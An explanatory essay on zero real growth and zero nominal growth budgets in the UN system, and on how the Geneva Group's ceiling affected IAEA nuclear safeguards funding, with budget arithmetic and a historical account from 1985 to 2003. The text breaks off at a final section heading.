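# Zero real growth budgets and the funding of international inspection

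## What is a zero real growth budget, and how does it differ from unpaid dues?

A zero real growth (ZRG) budget rises each year only by an agreed allowance for higher pay and prices, so the organisation can buy the same amount as the year before. Zero nominal growth (ZNG) is stricter because the sum of money stays the same while inflation reduces what it buys. Since the 1980s, the largest Western contributors to the United Nations, coordinating in an informal caucus called the Geneva Group, have pressed first ZRG and then ZNG on the UN's agencies, as John Carlson and John Tilemann recount in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (The Korea Times, 2026).

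Such limits cause the most difficulty when an agency's work grows for reasons outside its control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has worked under them for decades while the amount of material and number of sites it has to inspect kept growing. No comparable body exists for AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models, but a future AI inspectorate that depended on members' dues could face the same limits.

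### How the IAEA gets its money

The IAEA's core income is its regular budget, which its 180 member states approve together and must then pay for. The budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Nearly all of it comes from assessed contributions, the shares that members are obliged to pay. The General Conference, where every member has a seat, sets the shares each year, starting from the scale that the UN uses for its own budget. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) lists a base rate of 25% for the largest contributor and a rate of 0.001% for each of the 21 smallest. Assessed contributions come to €172.4 million for safeguards and €266.6 million for everything else. Some members still pay a reduced share of the safeguards part under a relief scheme that the IAEA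 is phasing out, and 32 states make up the difference.

Governments also give extrabudgetary contributions, which are voluntary money or help outside the regular budget, often for a purpose the donor chooses. For 2026 the IAEA listed €187.6 million of activities and investments that the regular budget could not fund and that would need donors. Voluntary contributions of all kinds made up 34.7% of the agency's revenue in 2025, according to the Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries. ZRG and ZNG mostly apply to assessed contributions, so a donor that supports a flat regular budget can still pay for projects it favours through voluntary contributions.

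The Director General and his staff draft the programme for two years at a time. The Board of Governors, a smaller body of member states, negotiates it and submits it to the General Conference for approval. Most UN agencies first send their figures to a committee of budget experts, but at the IAEA the Board does this work itself, according to *Budgeting in organizations of the United Nations system* by the UN inspectors Chernikov, al-Musawi and Seyoum (2024). The Conference also has to vote on the money every year. An amendment to the IAEA's Statute would allow two-year budgets, but two thirds of the members must accept it. Only 61 of 178 had done so by July 2023, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* (2024).

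Safeguards are the inspections and other checks the IAEA uses to verify that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. States declare what they hold, and inspectors visit the facilities to check the declarations against what is there. The system underpins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to The Korea Times, it covers some 180 countries and involves almost 3,000 verification activities in the field each year. Nuclear verification takes 39% of the operational regular budget, which is the regular budget without its small allocation for capital investment. The IAEA cannot drop this work, because its agreements with states oblige it to carry out the checks.

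### The arithmetic of a flat budget

Let B be last year's regular budget and a the price adjustment, the percentage added to cover higher pay and prices. If the new budget is B′, its real growth g is

g = B′ / (B(1 + a)) − 1

Under ZRG, g is zero and the new budget is B(1 + a). Under ZNG, the new budget is B, so real growth is 1/(1 + a) − 1, which is negative whenever a is positive and close to −a when a is small. After n years of ZNG with the same adjustment each year, the budget buys 1/(1 + a)ⁿ of what it bought at the start.

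Some or all of an increase in the IAEA's budget may only cover higher prices. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2020–2021* (IAEA, 2019) proposed raising the operational regular budget by €8.5 million, or 2.3%, made up of a 1.7% price adjustment and about 0.6% real growth. The 2025 budget was a zero real growth budget because the whole increase of €9.5 million was a 2.2% price adjustment.

A zero real growth budget therefore depends on the price adjustment, a. Since the 2020 budget, the IAEA has calculated a by the method in document GOV/INF/2018/8. The staff take a forecast of consumer price inflation in the euro area from the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, then add a correction factor. For 2020 the forecast was 1.5% and the correction was 0.2%. For 2025 they were 2.1% and 0.1%. For 2026 and 2027 the adjustment was 3.8% a year, including a correction of 1.8 percentage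 points.

The IAEA proposed a ZRG budget on this basis for 2026–2027, and the members, pleading financial constraints, agreed on ZNG instead. With a starting point of €442.1 million, the two paths look like this:

| € million | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZRG, at 3.8% a year | 442.1 | 458.9 | 476.3 |
| ZNG | 442.1 | 442.1 | 442.1 |
| Gap | 0 | 16.8 | 34.2 |

The gap roughly doubles in 2027 because two adjustments are missing by then. Together the two gaps come to €51.0 million, the reduction the IAEA reports for the two years. By 2027 the frozen budget would buy 92.8% (442.1/476.3) of what the ZRG budget would have bought. The 2027 budget still needed its own vote, but the draft update that members discussed in May 2026 kept the freeze.

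The 7% figure assumes that the agency's costs really rose by 3.8%. Measured against the inflation forecast alone, about 2% a year, the loss over two years is closer to 4%. The other 1.8 points are a correction, which in 2020 made up for staff costs that had already risen faster than the IAEA had expected. If the correction did the same in 2026, 7% is the right measure of the budget shortfall, though some of that shortfall dates from earlier years.

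### Why ZRG can squeeze as well

ZRG keeps an agency's real resources constant only if the price adjustment matches the rise in the agency's own costs, and the largest of those costs are outside its control. Salaries and benefits take up €324.1 million, or 74%, of the IAEA's operational regular budget. The UN General Assembly and the International Civil Service Commission decide on changes to pay and allowances across the UN's common system, and the participating organisations apply them, as Chernikov and colleagues explain. If pay rises by one percentage point more than the price adjustment, the IAEA must either cut posts or take the extra €3.2 million from the €112 million left for travel, equipment, contracts and buildings, reducing that amount by nearly 3%.

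A mismatch like this led to the 2020 correction. The Commission had reviewed the cost-of-living element of professional staff pay, costs rose more than the IAEA had anticipated, and the added 0.2% covered only part of the increase.

The price index can also misjudge an agency's costs because it tracks what households buy rather than what a nuclear laboratory buys, and because the forecasts are old by the time the money arrives. The IAEA built its 2025 budget on forecasts from October 2023. When inflation ran far ahead of expectations, the General Conference had to meet in special session on 27 January 2023 to add €19.4 million, or nearly 5%, to the budget it had already approved for that year, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2024–2025* (2023). For 2025, the IAEA expected extra energy costs of about €4.8 million a year, or 1.1% of the regular budget. The Director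 General chose to absorb them within zero real growth, so every programme had to find savings to cover them.

The ZRG formula has no term for workload, so even a perfect price index would not account for it. If the work grows by a fraction w each year, a ZRG budget provides 1/(1 + w)ⁿ of the original resources per unit of work after n years. At an illustrative growth rate of 3% a year, the agency has about a quarter less for each unit of work after ten years. If the budget is instead frozen in money terms and prices rise by 2% a year, the same growth in work leaves it with about 39% less. The IAEA's workload is in fact growing. The agency gained 20 members in the decade to 2025 and applies safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material.

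There is still a reasonable case for a ceiling, because without one managers have little reason to drop old activities when they take on new ones. When the IAEA prepared its 2020 budget, it first capped each programme at 95% of the previous year's money to find low-priority work it could stop. But zero real growth avoids harming output only if productivity gains or cuts to less useful work keep pace with workload. Under zero nominal growth, the savings have to keep pace with both workload and inflation.

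### Ceilings and withheld dues

A member can also put pressure on an agency by withholding, which means deliberately not paying, or delaying, an assessed contribution that is already due. Withholding is easy to confuse with a budget freeze at the moment because the IAEA has both a frozen budget and a cash shortage. According to the EU's (2026) statement to the Board of Governors, in June 2026 the agency had enough money to cover operations only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid. Not all of those members can have been withholding, since some governments are merely slow to pay. The accounts don't record why a member hasn't paid, and late payment causes the same cash shortage as withholding.

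A government that withholds its dues breaks the IAEA's financial regulations, which make contributions payable in full within thirty days of the Director General's request or on the first day of the budget year, whichever is later. A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years in arrears, so a government can pay a year late every year and keep voting. Limiting the budget to zero real growth is within the rules, because members have the right to set the budget at any figure they agree on. Chernikov and colleagues found that UN organisations have no fixed policies on the level of their budgets, and that governing bodies usually adopt ZRG or ZNG case by case. In May 2026 the Group of 77 stated that the current freeze set no precedent against the 2018 price method. A ceiling can still put the IAEA in a difficult legal position, because the agency is obliged to inspect and members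 can lawfully approve a budget too small for the inspections their own agreements require. The EU (2026) argued that month that the agency must have the resources to meet its legal obligations.

Unpaid dues are also much easier to see. The IAEA's *Report of the Director General on the Agency's Financial Statements* for 2024 has an annex on outstanding contributions. The UN publishes a running total, which stood at $1.586 billion on 1 December 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Under a budget ceiling, if the members approve €442.1 million and pay it in full, they owe nothing more, even if the agency needed a larger budget. The cut for 2026–2027 is unusually visible because the IAEA first proposed a ZRG budget and then reported how much the members had taken off it. For 2024–2025 the Director General proposed ZRG from the outset, so there was no higher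 proposal to compare it with. The work that such a budget cannot cover may appear in the IAEA's list of unfunded activities, or it may not be recorded at all.

A single government can withhold its dues without anyone's agreement. The United States and China together account for 45% of the IAEA's annual budget, according to The Korea Times, so late payment by either is enough to disrupt the agency's plans. A budget ceiling, by contrast, needs the support of other members, who sometimes give it despite their stated concerns. The EU warned that consecutive ZNG budgets entail "real cuts" and could not last without affecting the agency's work, then supported the 2027 draft in the interest of consensus. Even the largest contributor, at a base rate of 25%, saves only a little over €4 million from the freeze in 2026. But every member, including those that objected, owes less than it would have under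 ZRG, and the whole membership shares responsibility for the result.

Late payment of dues can repair much of the damage from withholding them. Delayed payments in 2023 left the IAEA with what the Director General called unprecedented liquidity challenges, but its finances recovered in 2024 once members paid. Late payment doesn't undo all the damage, since the agency may by then have postponed some activities and cancelled others. A cash reserve can help cover the gap until dues arrive, so the EU backed a proposal to enlarge the IAEA's Working Capital Fund to one twelfth of the regular budget, about a month's spending. A reserve cannot make up for the ceiling set by a zero real growth budget, because no late payment will arrive to refill it.

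A freeze also lowers the base for every budget that follows. If the IAEA returned to ZRG in 2028 with a price adjustment of 2%, its budget would be €450.9 million, compared with €485.9 million if it had kept to ZRG throughout. Even if every member paid in full on 1 January, the agency would be €35 million short of its old purchasing power. The shortfall would recur each year until members voted for an increase larger than the price adjustment.

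## How did the Geneva Group make flat budgets the rule in the UN agencies?

The governments in the Geneva Group paid most of the UN agencies' dues. They agreed among themselves on a limit for an agency's budget and told the agency before the budget was settled. The group has no formal power over any agency, and its members hold a small minority of the votes, but the other member states usually went along because UN bodies prefer to adopt budgets by consensus. By the mid-1980s zero real growth was the general policy of the main contributors, and by 1991 the agencies' own finance officials were applying it to the budgets they reviewed together.

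### A caucus of large contributors

The Geneva Group dates from 1964. Former colonies were joining the UN as they became independent, and its membership had grown from 51 states in 1945 to 115. Each new member had a vote on the budget, though most could afford only a token share of it. Tilemann and Carlson write in The Korea Times that the major Western contributors began consulting in the 1960s to restrain the costs of this rapid expansion.

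The United States and the United Kingdom co-chair the Geneva Group. All 18 members attended one of its Consultative Level Meetings, where senior foreign-policy officials led the US and UK delegations, according to U.S. Mission Geneva's *U.S. and UK Host Geneva Group Consultative Level Meetings*. Its counterpart, the New York Group, also sent representatives. Geneva is a practical base for this work because diplomats at a single mission can follow the budgets of several agencies. The area around the lake has 43 international organisations, according to Global Challenges' *Figures on International Geneva and Impact of US Cuts* (2025).

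Members of the Geneva Group usually pay at least 1% of UN dues, but paying that much does not seem to guarantee membership. China paid 15.25% of the UN's regular budget in 2024, second only to the United States at 22%, and still appears to be outside the group. Tilemann and Carlson describe the group as an alliance of Western contributors, and China usually negotiates on UN budgets alongside the Group of 77. China's apparent absence leaves a larger gap among the major contributors than there was in the mid-1980s, when six countries paid about 65% of the regular budget and all of them except the Soviet Union were Western states or close allies. The group can reach a common position without China, but it still needs China to consent, or at least not object, when a budget comes up for adoption.

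The American position has changed too. President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2025, and the country will leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, at the end of 2026. A government that leaves an agency no longer has to fund it, but it also loses its say in how much the remaining members pay.

### Measuring real growth

A zero real growth rule only works if a budget document separates extra work from higher prices. The UN agencies developed that separation in the 1970s through the Consultative Committee on Administrative Questions, where their finance officials met. In 1969 the committee had agreed on "full budgeting", which meant that each budget should include every rise in prices and salaries that an agency could foresee for the whole period, according to UN CEB's *Budgeting Methods*, a digest of the committee's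 decisions. In 1976 it added that an agency should show the cost of inflation separately from programme changes. The following March it agreed to present current and proposed budgets so that readers could easily see the real growth between them.

They also had to decide what counted as growth. By 1979 the committee had common definitions of a "cost increase" and a "programme increase", and it classed programme increases as one kind of real increase. From 1980 the agencies in Geneva met before each budget round to discuss what exchange rate and inflation rate to assume for Switzerland. With shared assumptions, a government could compare real growth at two Geneva agencies without adjusting for different forecasts.

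The finance officials probably wanted these rules for their own protection, because inflation and currency swings were making their budgets look extravagant. The committee's own secretariat, for example, had an approved budget of $575,900 for 1978–1979, calculated at 2.51 Swiss francs to the dollar. By September 1978 the dollar had fallen to 1.93 francs and the estimate had risen 27%, to $730,500. The entire increase came from higher costs, and the secretariat was planning no additional work.

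The same figures later made a ceiling easier to apply, because once every agency reported its real growth separately, the contributors could ask for it to be zero.

### When zero real growth became the policy

Writers date the shift to zero real growth to the early 1980s, 1985 or the mid-1980s. These dates are compatible because the limit applied to individual budgets several years before governments declared it a general policy.

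UN CEB's *Jointly financed activities*, which covers the small bodies that the agencies pay for together, describes an early case of a budget with no real growth. In March 1979 the finance committee decided that its secretariat needed another professional post to handle a growing workload. The budget experts who advise the UN General Assembly rejected the request. By September 1980 the committee had concluded that the work had not grown as expected and that the existing staff could manage. In March 1981 it asked for no real growth in the 1982–1983 budget. The office was small, and the decision may have had nothing to do with the Geneva Group, but the idea was already in use.

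The general policy was already in place by 23 July 1986, when the British MP David Clark asked whether the government supported zero growth for the forestry, agriculture and environment offices of the multilateral agencies. The minister, Tim Eggar, replied that it favoured zero real growth in the overall budgets of all UN specialised agencies financed by assessed contributions (Hansard, 1986). The specialised agencies are the self-governing organisations of the UN system, such as the WHO and the International Labour Organization (ILO).

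The Kassebaum Amendment of August 1985 required the United States to underpay its assessed contributions by 20% until the UN system adopted budget reforms acceptable to the US administration. The American share of the UN budget was then 25%, so the underpayment amounted to 5% of the organisation's assessed income. *The United Nations system under stress* (1991), an article on the WHO, the ILO and the Food and Agriculture Organization, treats the amendment as a separate source of financial pressure from the zero growth policy, which it attributes to the main contributing states as a group.

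The Geneva Group's ceiling and the American law probably reinforced each other. An agency head who had just lost part of the largest contribution had good reason to propose a budget that the other large contributors would accept and pay. Because the two pressures came within a few years of each other, it is hard to say how quickly the ceiling would have spread without the law.

### How a small group sets a ceiling

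The Geneva Group's 18 members hold 9% of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly, too few to impose a budget or even to block one that needs a two-thirds majority. They therefore have to establish the budget ceiling before any vote.

The work begins inside each government. In the United States, one bureau of the State Department handles administrative and management policy for 56 international organisations, according to State Department OIG's *Review of the Bureau of International Organization Affairs’ Efforts* (2026). Its staff read UN oversight reports and the agendas for governing-body meetings, and receive information from seven American missions to the UN. The staff then write policy papers and advise the diplomats who negotiate. The bureau's strategy for 2018–2021 included "cost containment and budget discipline" among its objectives.

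A general rule is useful to an office that follows so many organisations. Officials have to understand an agency's programme to judge whether it needs 4% more, but they can check for real growth by reading a single line of its budget. The ministry that works with an agency may also want it to expand, as health officials may with the WHO, while the foreign ministry officials who pay the dues see the combined bill for every organisation.

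The governments then compare positions at regular meetings of the Geneva Group. The senior officials at its Consultative Level Meetings come from the capitals and can commit their governments to the same position in several agencies. High-level officials from UN organisations also gave presentations at the meeting that U.S. Mission Geneva described. An agency's leaders can therefore learn before a formal debate what the main contributors will accept.

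The most important step comes when the agency drafts its budget. A director-general who expects the largest contributors to refuse any real growth has little to gain by asking for it, because the request would take months of negotiation, use up some goodwill and probably fail. It is easier to propose zero real growth from the start, as the IAEA's Director General did for 2024–2025, and concentrate on dividing up the money. This self-censorship is hard for outsiders to prove because there is no record of a larger budget that was never drafted.

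The finance committee's decisions are about the closest thing to direct evidence in the published record. In September 1986 the committee agreed that the shared bodies had to face the same constraints as the agencies that paid for them. It wanted the shared bodies' budgets for 1988–1989 to stay within the 1986–1987 limits in real terms. In March 1991 it called zero real growth a principle "of primary importance" and said it would follow the principle as long as governments continued to insist on it for the agencies' own budgets. The agencies imposed the ceiling on these small budgets themselves, without any government having to argue for it.

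In 1995 the committee wrote this order into its procedure. In the autumn of every even-numbered year, it would recommend a level of resources for each shared body. The following spring, the body would submit a proposed programme planned to fit that level.

Deciding by consensus helps the large contributors hold the budget ceiling in the final negotiation. State Department OIG says the United States relies on negotiation and coalition-building because the UN makes decisions by consensus and its 192 other members have their own interests. Consensus also gives the large contributors more weight than their votes would. A majority could in principle approve a bigger budget over their objections, but it would depend on them to pay for much of the increase, and after 1985 nobody could assume that they would.

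The ceiling still did not always hold. In 1995 the finance committee complained that budgets sent to the General Assembly for approval often did not match the levels the committee had recommended. It cited the budgets of the Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews how UN organisations work, and the International Civil Service Commission, which deals with staff pay. Restraint seems to have been weaker where the whole membership made the final decision, although these sums were small and the large contributors may not have thought them worth contesting.

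The Geneva Group's own part in this is less certain. UN CEB attributes the insistence on zero real growth to "Governments" in general, while Tilemann and Carlson say that the group imposed it. Britain and the United States wanted tight budgets and would have pressed for them without the group. The group probably contributed by making the demand the same in every agency, so that no secretariat could hope for better terms than another.

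### From zero real growth to zero nominal growth

The change from zero real growth to zero nominal growth was gradual. Governments first asked the agencies to absorb part of their cost increases by finding savings elsewhere. In 1987 the finance committee said the agencies were held to zero real growth and, where reasonably possible, had to absorb increases due to inflation and exchange rates. In 1993 it noted that governments sometimes required the agencies to absorb part of these costs. By February 1995 it was applying zero real growth to the shared bodies and seeking outright reductions where feasible.

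Partial absorption lies between the two rules. If a is the price adjustment and s is the share of it that an agency must absorb, real growth is

g = −sa / (1 + a)

With s at zero this is ZRG, and with s at one it is ZNG. Most agencies budget for two years at a time, so suppose that costs rise by 8% from one budget to the next. Starting from 100, the position after five such budgets is:

| Share of cost increases absorbed | Budget in money | Purchasing power |
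|---|---|---|
| None (ZRG) | 146.9 | 100.0 |
| Half | 121.7 | 82.8 |
| All (ZNG) | 100.0 | 68.1 |

An agency that absorbs half of its cost increases loses 17% of its purchasing power in ten years, even though each budget is larger than the last. A government that supported such a budget could truthfully say it had voted for an increase.

Absorption also undermined full budgeting, under which the agencies had agreed to forecast their costs and include them in the budget. Under ZNG they still made the forecast, but the contributors used it to work out how much each agency would have to save, as they did with the IAEA's budget for 2026.

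Unpaid dues added to the pressure for flat budgets. In March 1993 the finance committee reported that non-payment and late payment had forced the agencies to look for savings beyond those that zero growth required. A temporary cash shortage can also weaken an agency's case for its next budget, because if the agency got through a year on 95% of its money, contributors can argue that it never needed the other 5%, even if it had to postpone work.

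Tilemann and Carlson give only a rough date for the later move to ZNG. The committee's decisions suggest that partial absorption was an occasional demand in the late 1980s and a familiar one by 1993. They do not show a single year in which all the agencies adopted a full nominal freeze, and there probably was none, since each governing body adopts its own budget.

### The case for a ceiling

The large contributors' basic complaint is that most of the states that decide on spending pay little of the bill. If a UN budget rises by $10 million, a country that pays 22% of it owes another $2.2 million and a country at the minimum rate of 0.001% owes another $100, but each has one vote. The second country therefore has reason to support almost any programme that benefits it, even one that achieves much less than it costs. A ceiling on the budget protects the large contributors from repeated decisions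 of this kind.

That argument assumes that spending rises when those who approve it pay only a small part of the cost. The shared bodies offer some evidence for this, since each agency paid only a fraction of their budgets and had little reason to control them. In 1987 the finance committee found that these budgets had grown more than twice as fast in dollar terms since 1975 as the agencies' combined regular budgets. The comparison doesn't account for any extra work the bodies had taken on, but the officials who made it were responsible for agency finances, and the result worried them enough to recommend a ceiling.

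A ceiling also forces members to set priorities, which they otherwise tend to avoid because every existing programme matters to some state. The committee accepted this logic in 1991, when it stated that new priorities had to fit within the existing programme. In 1986, according to Hansard, the British government wanted zero growth in the total but expected spending within it to reflect current priorities.

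The waste and fraud that contributors can also cite are a better argument for close supervision than for a flat budget, since a dishonest official can steal from a frozen budget as easily as from a growing one. In 2007 a UN task force reported that it had found over $25 million in misappropriated money and ten schemes to defraud the organisation, which affected contracts worth more than $600 million. The State Department OIG credits the later improvement to changes in procurement, including stronger investigators and an independent system for challenging contract awards. One of the worst recent cases, the misconduct that came to light in 2022 at the UN Office for Project Services, would not have been prevented by a limit on assessed contributions, because that office is funded by fees for its services.

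Results-based budgeting, in which an agency justifies its spending by the outcomes it expects, is another way to deal with weak priorities. UN organisations began to introduce it in the late 1990s. JIU (2024), the report by Chernikov and colleagues for the Joint Inspection Unit, calls this a substantial shift from the earlier focus on activities. Results-based budgeting gives members a reason to fund one programme more generously than another, which a growth ceiling cannot do.

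### Why a uniform ceiling is a problem

The main objection to the Geneva Group's policy is that it applied the same limit to very different organisations. Tilemann and Carlson argue that the group imposed zero growth regardless of an agency's role or relative importance, and they call the policy a blunt instrument that achieved very little. They want contributors to treat agencies differently as the demands on them change. Tilemann was chief of staff to two Directors General of the IAEA, so he saw the effects directly, but he worked for an agency that wanted more money.

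The objection holds even if the contributors are right about waste and priorities. A ceiling lets an agency move money from an old programme to a new one, but it doesn't move money between agencies. Suppose two agencies each have a budget of 100, and over ten years one agency's work grows by 30% while the other's shrinks by 30%. Under ZRG both still have 100, so the first has 23% less for each unit of work and the second has 43% more.

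A ceiling on the combined total would avoid this. The first agency could receive 130 and the second 70, at no extra cost. The agencies tried something close to this with the secretariats of their joint committees. In July 1993 they agreed that these budgets and their staff should not grow overall, but that resources could be moved from one budget to another. They could do this because one finance committee reviewed all the budgets together.

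The specialised agencies have no such common reviewer. Each has its own governing body and scale of contributions, and a saving at one reduces what its members owe without adding to another agency's budget. The Geneva Group came closest to filling that role, because its members looked at many agencies at once and paid a large share of each one's budget. They could have agreed to restrain some budgets more than others.

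The Geneva Group may have had a practical reason not to exempt any agency. Eighteen governments can agree on zero real growth without agreeing on which agencies matter most. Once they allow an exception for nuclear inspections, a government that cares more about food or health will ask for another, and each director-general will argue that his agency's work is exceptional too. A rule with no exceptions is easier to defend, even if everyone knows that it suits some agencies badly. Tilemann and Carlson do not explain who would decide between the agencies or how the large contributors would keep the total under control.

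Governments distinguished between agencies through funding outside the regular budget. Tilemann and Carlson report that some governments insisted on lower budgets regardless of the real costs, then gave extrabudgetary money to the programmes they considered vital. This money did not help the rest of an agency's programme, including work that every member had approved but no donor wanted to fund.

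## What did the ceiling do to nuclear inspections between 1985 and 2003?

Under zero real growth, the IAEA's safeguards budget rose much more slowly than the amount of nuclear material the agency had to check. More efficient inspections made up part of the difference, but by the 1990s the agency's cameras were failing and it was missing some of its inspection goals. The ceiling probably wasn't why the IAEA failed to find Iraq's secret weapons programme, because inspectors were checking only the sites and material that Iraq had declared. It did shape the reforms that followed, since member states expected the IAEA to start looking for undeclared activities without a larger budget.

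### Budget and workload

Safeguards were under strain before the ceiling began. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported in *Implementation of International Nuclear Safeguards* (1981) that the number of facilities and the amount of material under safeguards had grown rapidly, and that the IAEA needed more technical, political and financial support. The IAEA's *The Annual Report for 1993* (1994) calls 1993 the ninth year of zero real growth, so the ceiling began in 1985.

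The IAEA counts the material under safeguards in significant quantities. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The agency measures its work in the field in person-days of inspection. One person-day is up to eight hours of access to a facility by one inspector on a single day.

The figures for 1989 to 1998 in the table below come from GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998). The 1984 budget and the forecasts come from the IAEA's *The Financing of Safeguards* (1990), the 2003 budget from the IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2003* (2002), and the number of states in 2004 from the IAEA's *Annual Report 2004*. A dash marks a period without a comparable figure.

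| | Mid-1980s | About 1990 | About 1997 | About 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular safeguards budget, 1997 dollars | – | $68.4m (1990) | $80.9m (1997) | – |
| Regular safeguards budget, dollars of the year | $32.4m (1984) | $54.2m (1990) | $78.3m (1997) | $88.3m (2003) |
| Significant quantities | – | 52,413 (1989) | 94,294 (1996) | – |
| Installations, as forecast in 1990 | – | 962 (1991) | 1,035 (1997) | – |
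| Inspection effort, as forecast in 1990 | – | 10,900 (1991) | 12,000 (1997) | – |
| States under safeguards | – | – | about 134 (1998) | 152 (2004) |

Only the budgets from 1989 to 1997 are adjusted for inflation. The 1984 figure is what members owed for safeguards that year, and it may include overheads that the later figures leave out. The dollar fell sharply against the Austrian schilling after 1985, and the IAEA pays most of its costs in Vienna, so part of the apparent jump between 1984 and 1990 comes from the change in the exchange rate. The current-dollar budgets for 1990, 1997 and 2003 all use a rate of 12.70 schillings to the dollar, or the euro equivalent, but are not adjusted for inflation.

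The rows for installations and inspection effort are IAEA forecasts from July 1990, which assumed that no new countries would accept full safeguards. The forecast gives no unit for inspection effort, but it is probably person-days. The IAEA reported 2,302 inspections for 2004, which cannot be compared with person-days because one inspection can occupy several inspectors for several days. The 1998 count of states covers those GAO listed as subject to inspections, while the 2004 count covers states with an agreement in force.

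Material under safeguards grew by 80% between 1989 and 1996, while the regular safeguards budget grew by 14% in real terms. GAO calculated that the cost of safeguarding one significant quantity, including voluntary contributions, fell by 28%, from $1,359 to $978. The $978 figure seems to be based on 1997 spending rather than 1996 spending. Using GAO's figure for 1996 spending, the cost would be about $938, a fall of 31%.

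But inspectors' work grew more slowly than the amount of material. When a reactor adds spent fuel to a storage pool already monitored by an IAEA camera, the number of significant quantities rises but inspectors have little more to do. In the 1990 forecast, inspection effort grew by only 10% between 1991 and 1997. If every state without nuclear weapons had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, effort in 1997 would have been 48% above the 1991 forecast.

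The outcome fell between the two forecasts. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa accepted full safeguards, while India, Pakistan, Israel and Cuba did not. The break-up of the Soviet Union then added several states with large nuclear programmes, which neither forecast had allowed for. The IAEA had expected to need 6% more money in real terms by 1997 without the additional states and 31% more with all of them. By GAO's measure, it received 17% more. Ordinary inspections were therefore squeezed, but much less than the 80% growth in material suggests.

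### How long the savings lasted

Kessler (1989), in *Zero-Real Growth Budgets and External Support*, wrote that through the mid-1980s greater efficiency and the end of some low-priority programmes had allowed limited growth in safeguards. He reported that by 1989 the purchasing power of the safeguards budget had not risen for several years. He expected it to stay flat into the 1990s while the amount of material and the number of facilities kept increasing. Kessler worked for the US State Department, which supported the ceiling, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its effects.

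GAO's figures support him for the next few years. In 1997 dollars, the regular safeguards budget was $68.7 million in 1989 and $69.7 million in 1992. It then rose every year to $80.9 million in 1997. GAO put real growth over the whole period at 2.28% a year, which seems inconsistent with a policy of zero real growth.

Part of the explanation is that GAO and the IAEA measured prices differently. GAO adjusted for general inflation in the United States and Austria, so it counted any pay rise above inflation as real growth. The IAEA adjusted for the prices of the things it bought and for expected salary increases. A State Department official told GAO that the IAEA's method showed less growth. The difference can be large. According to the IAEA, the pay of its professional staff rose by 10.9% in 2001, and GAO's method would count most of that rise as growth even though it would not fund any extra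 inspections.

The IAEA's real capacity to inspect therefore probably grew by less than 2.28% a year. Between 1997 and 2003, the safeguards budget rose by about 2% a year in money terms. The price adjustment for 2003 alone was 2.7%, so purchasing power was probably close to flat again. Before that adjustment, the 2003 safeguards budget was 0.2% smaller than the 2002 budget.

### Old cameras and missed goals

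The shortage mainly affected equipment. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* (1993) found that budget constraints had kept the IAEA from maintaining or upgrading its equipment and from meeting its inspection goals. Five years later, the agency still had 300 to 400 obsolete surveillance systems to replace. Inspectors' salaries, which made up 58% of the direct cost of inspections in 1996, were harder to postpone than equipment purchases because an agency can keep an old camera for another year without breaking a contract.

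Postponing equipment purchases led to higher costs later. In 1990 the IAEA expected to need about $7 million for equipment and supplies in 1999, at 1991 prices. By 1998 it was seeking $15.2 million in voluntary contributions for safeguards equipment for 1999. Some of the increase was for remote monitoring, which the agency was only beginning to introduce, but much of the rest was probably for overdue replacements.

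Old cameras made inspections less reliable. Inspectors use cameras and seals to confirm that nobody has moved material between visits, and if a camera fails they may have to measure the material again. The IAEA told GAO that camera failures were the main reason it missed its safeguards goals. According to a June 1997 State Department cable, the IAEA's record on unirradiated highly enriched uranium and plutonium had not kept pace with the workload. Those are the materials a state could most readily turn into a weapon. The IAEA still concluded that nobody had diverted the material under safeguards, but it had less confidence in that conclusion.

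The agency also found ways to do the same work with fewer visits. Under the New Partnership Approach, it began to coordinate inspections and share equipment costs with Euratom, the European Union's own nuclear inspectorate. The IAEA's head of safeguards said this had saved more than 1,500 person-days of inspection. If the 1990 forecast was in person-days, that is about 14% of the effort planned for 1991. The saving did not necessarily weaken safeguards, since both sets of inspectors had been checking many of the same facilities. Even so, the IAEA warned its members in May 1997 that it lacked the resources to keep up with its growing workload.

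### The unpaid dues of the early 1990s

GAO blamed the shortages it found in 1993 on both limits on budget growth and unpaid contributions. The IAEA cut its 1993 appropriation of about $201 million by $24 million, or 12%, because it expected some members not to pay. That cut was far larger than the real growth the ceiling could have prevented that year.

The IAEA's annual report does not name the countries that the agency expected not to pay in full. Russia is the obvious candidate, since it had taken over the Soviet Union's membership during an economic collapse. In 1984 the Soviet Union's base rate was 10.55%, and the separately assessed Ukrainian and Byelorussian republics brought the total to 12.2%, very close to the size of the cut. Non-payment by the Soviet successor states is therefore a plausible explanation, but the rates had changed by 1993 and the match could be a coincidence.

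Safeguards seem to have escaped most of the cut. In GAO's constant-price figures, regular spending on safeguards was 2% below budget in 1993 and 4% below in 1994. The comparison is rough because the IAEA converted its budgets and its spending at different exchange rates. Still, it suggests that other programmes absorbed more of the shortfall or that some of the money arrived later. In 1993 the IAEA also did $10.5 million of work it had postponed from earlier years.

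Countries outside the former Soviet Union also paid late. In August 2000, diplomats warned that the IAEA might be unable to meet its payroll by the end of the month because the United States and others had not paid on time (Los Angeles Times, 2000). The agency had already defaulted on $1 million of travel expenses.

Dues that arrive late can leave an agency with a year-end surplus. In 1993 GAO recommended letting the IAEA spend such surpluses on its programmes. The State Department preferred to decide case by case, and members later used the 1999 cash surplus for a special purchase of safeguards equipment in the 2002 budget. Unpaid dues may therefore have contributed a good deal to the equipment problems that GAO described in 1993. By 1998 those problems had lasted through several years of real growth in safeguards spending, and GAO attributed the continuing gap between the agency's duties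 and its regular budget to the ceiling and to how members divided the money.

### Why safeguards could not grow alone

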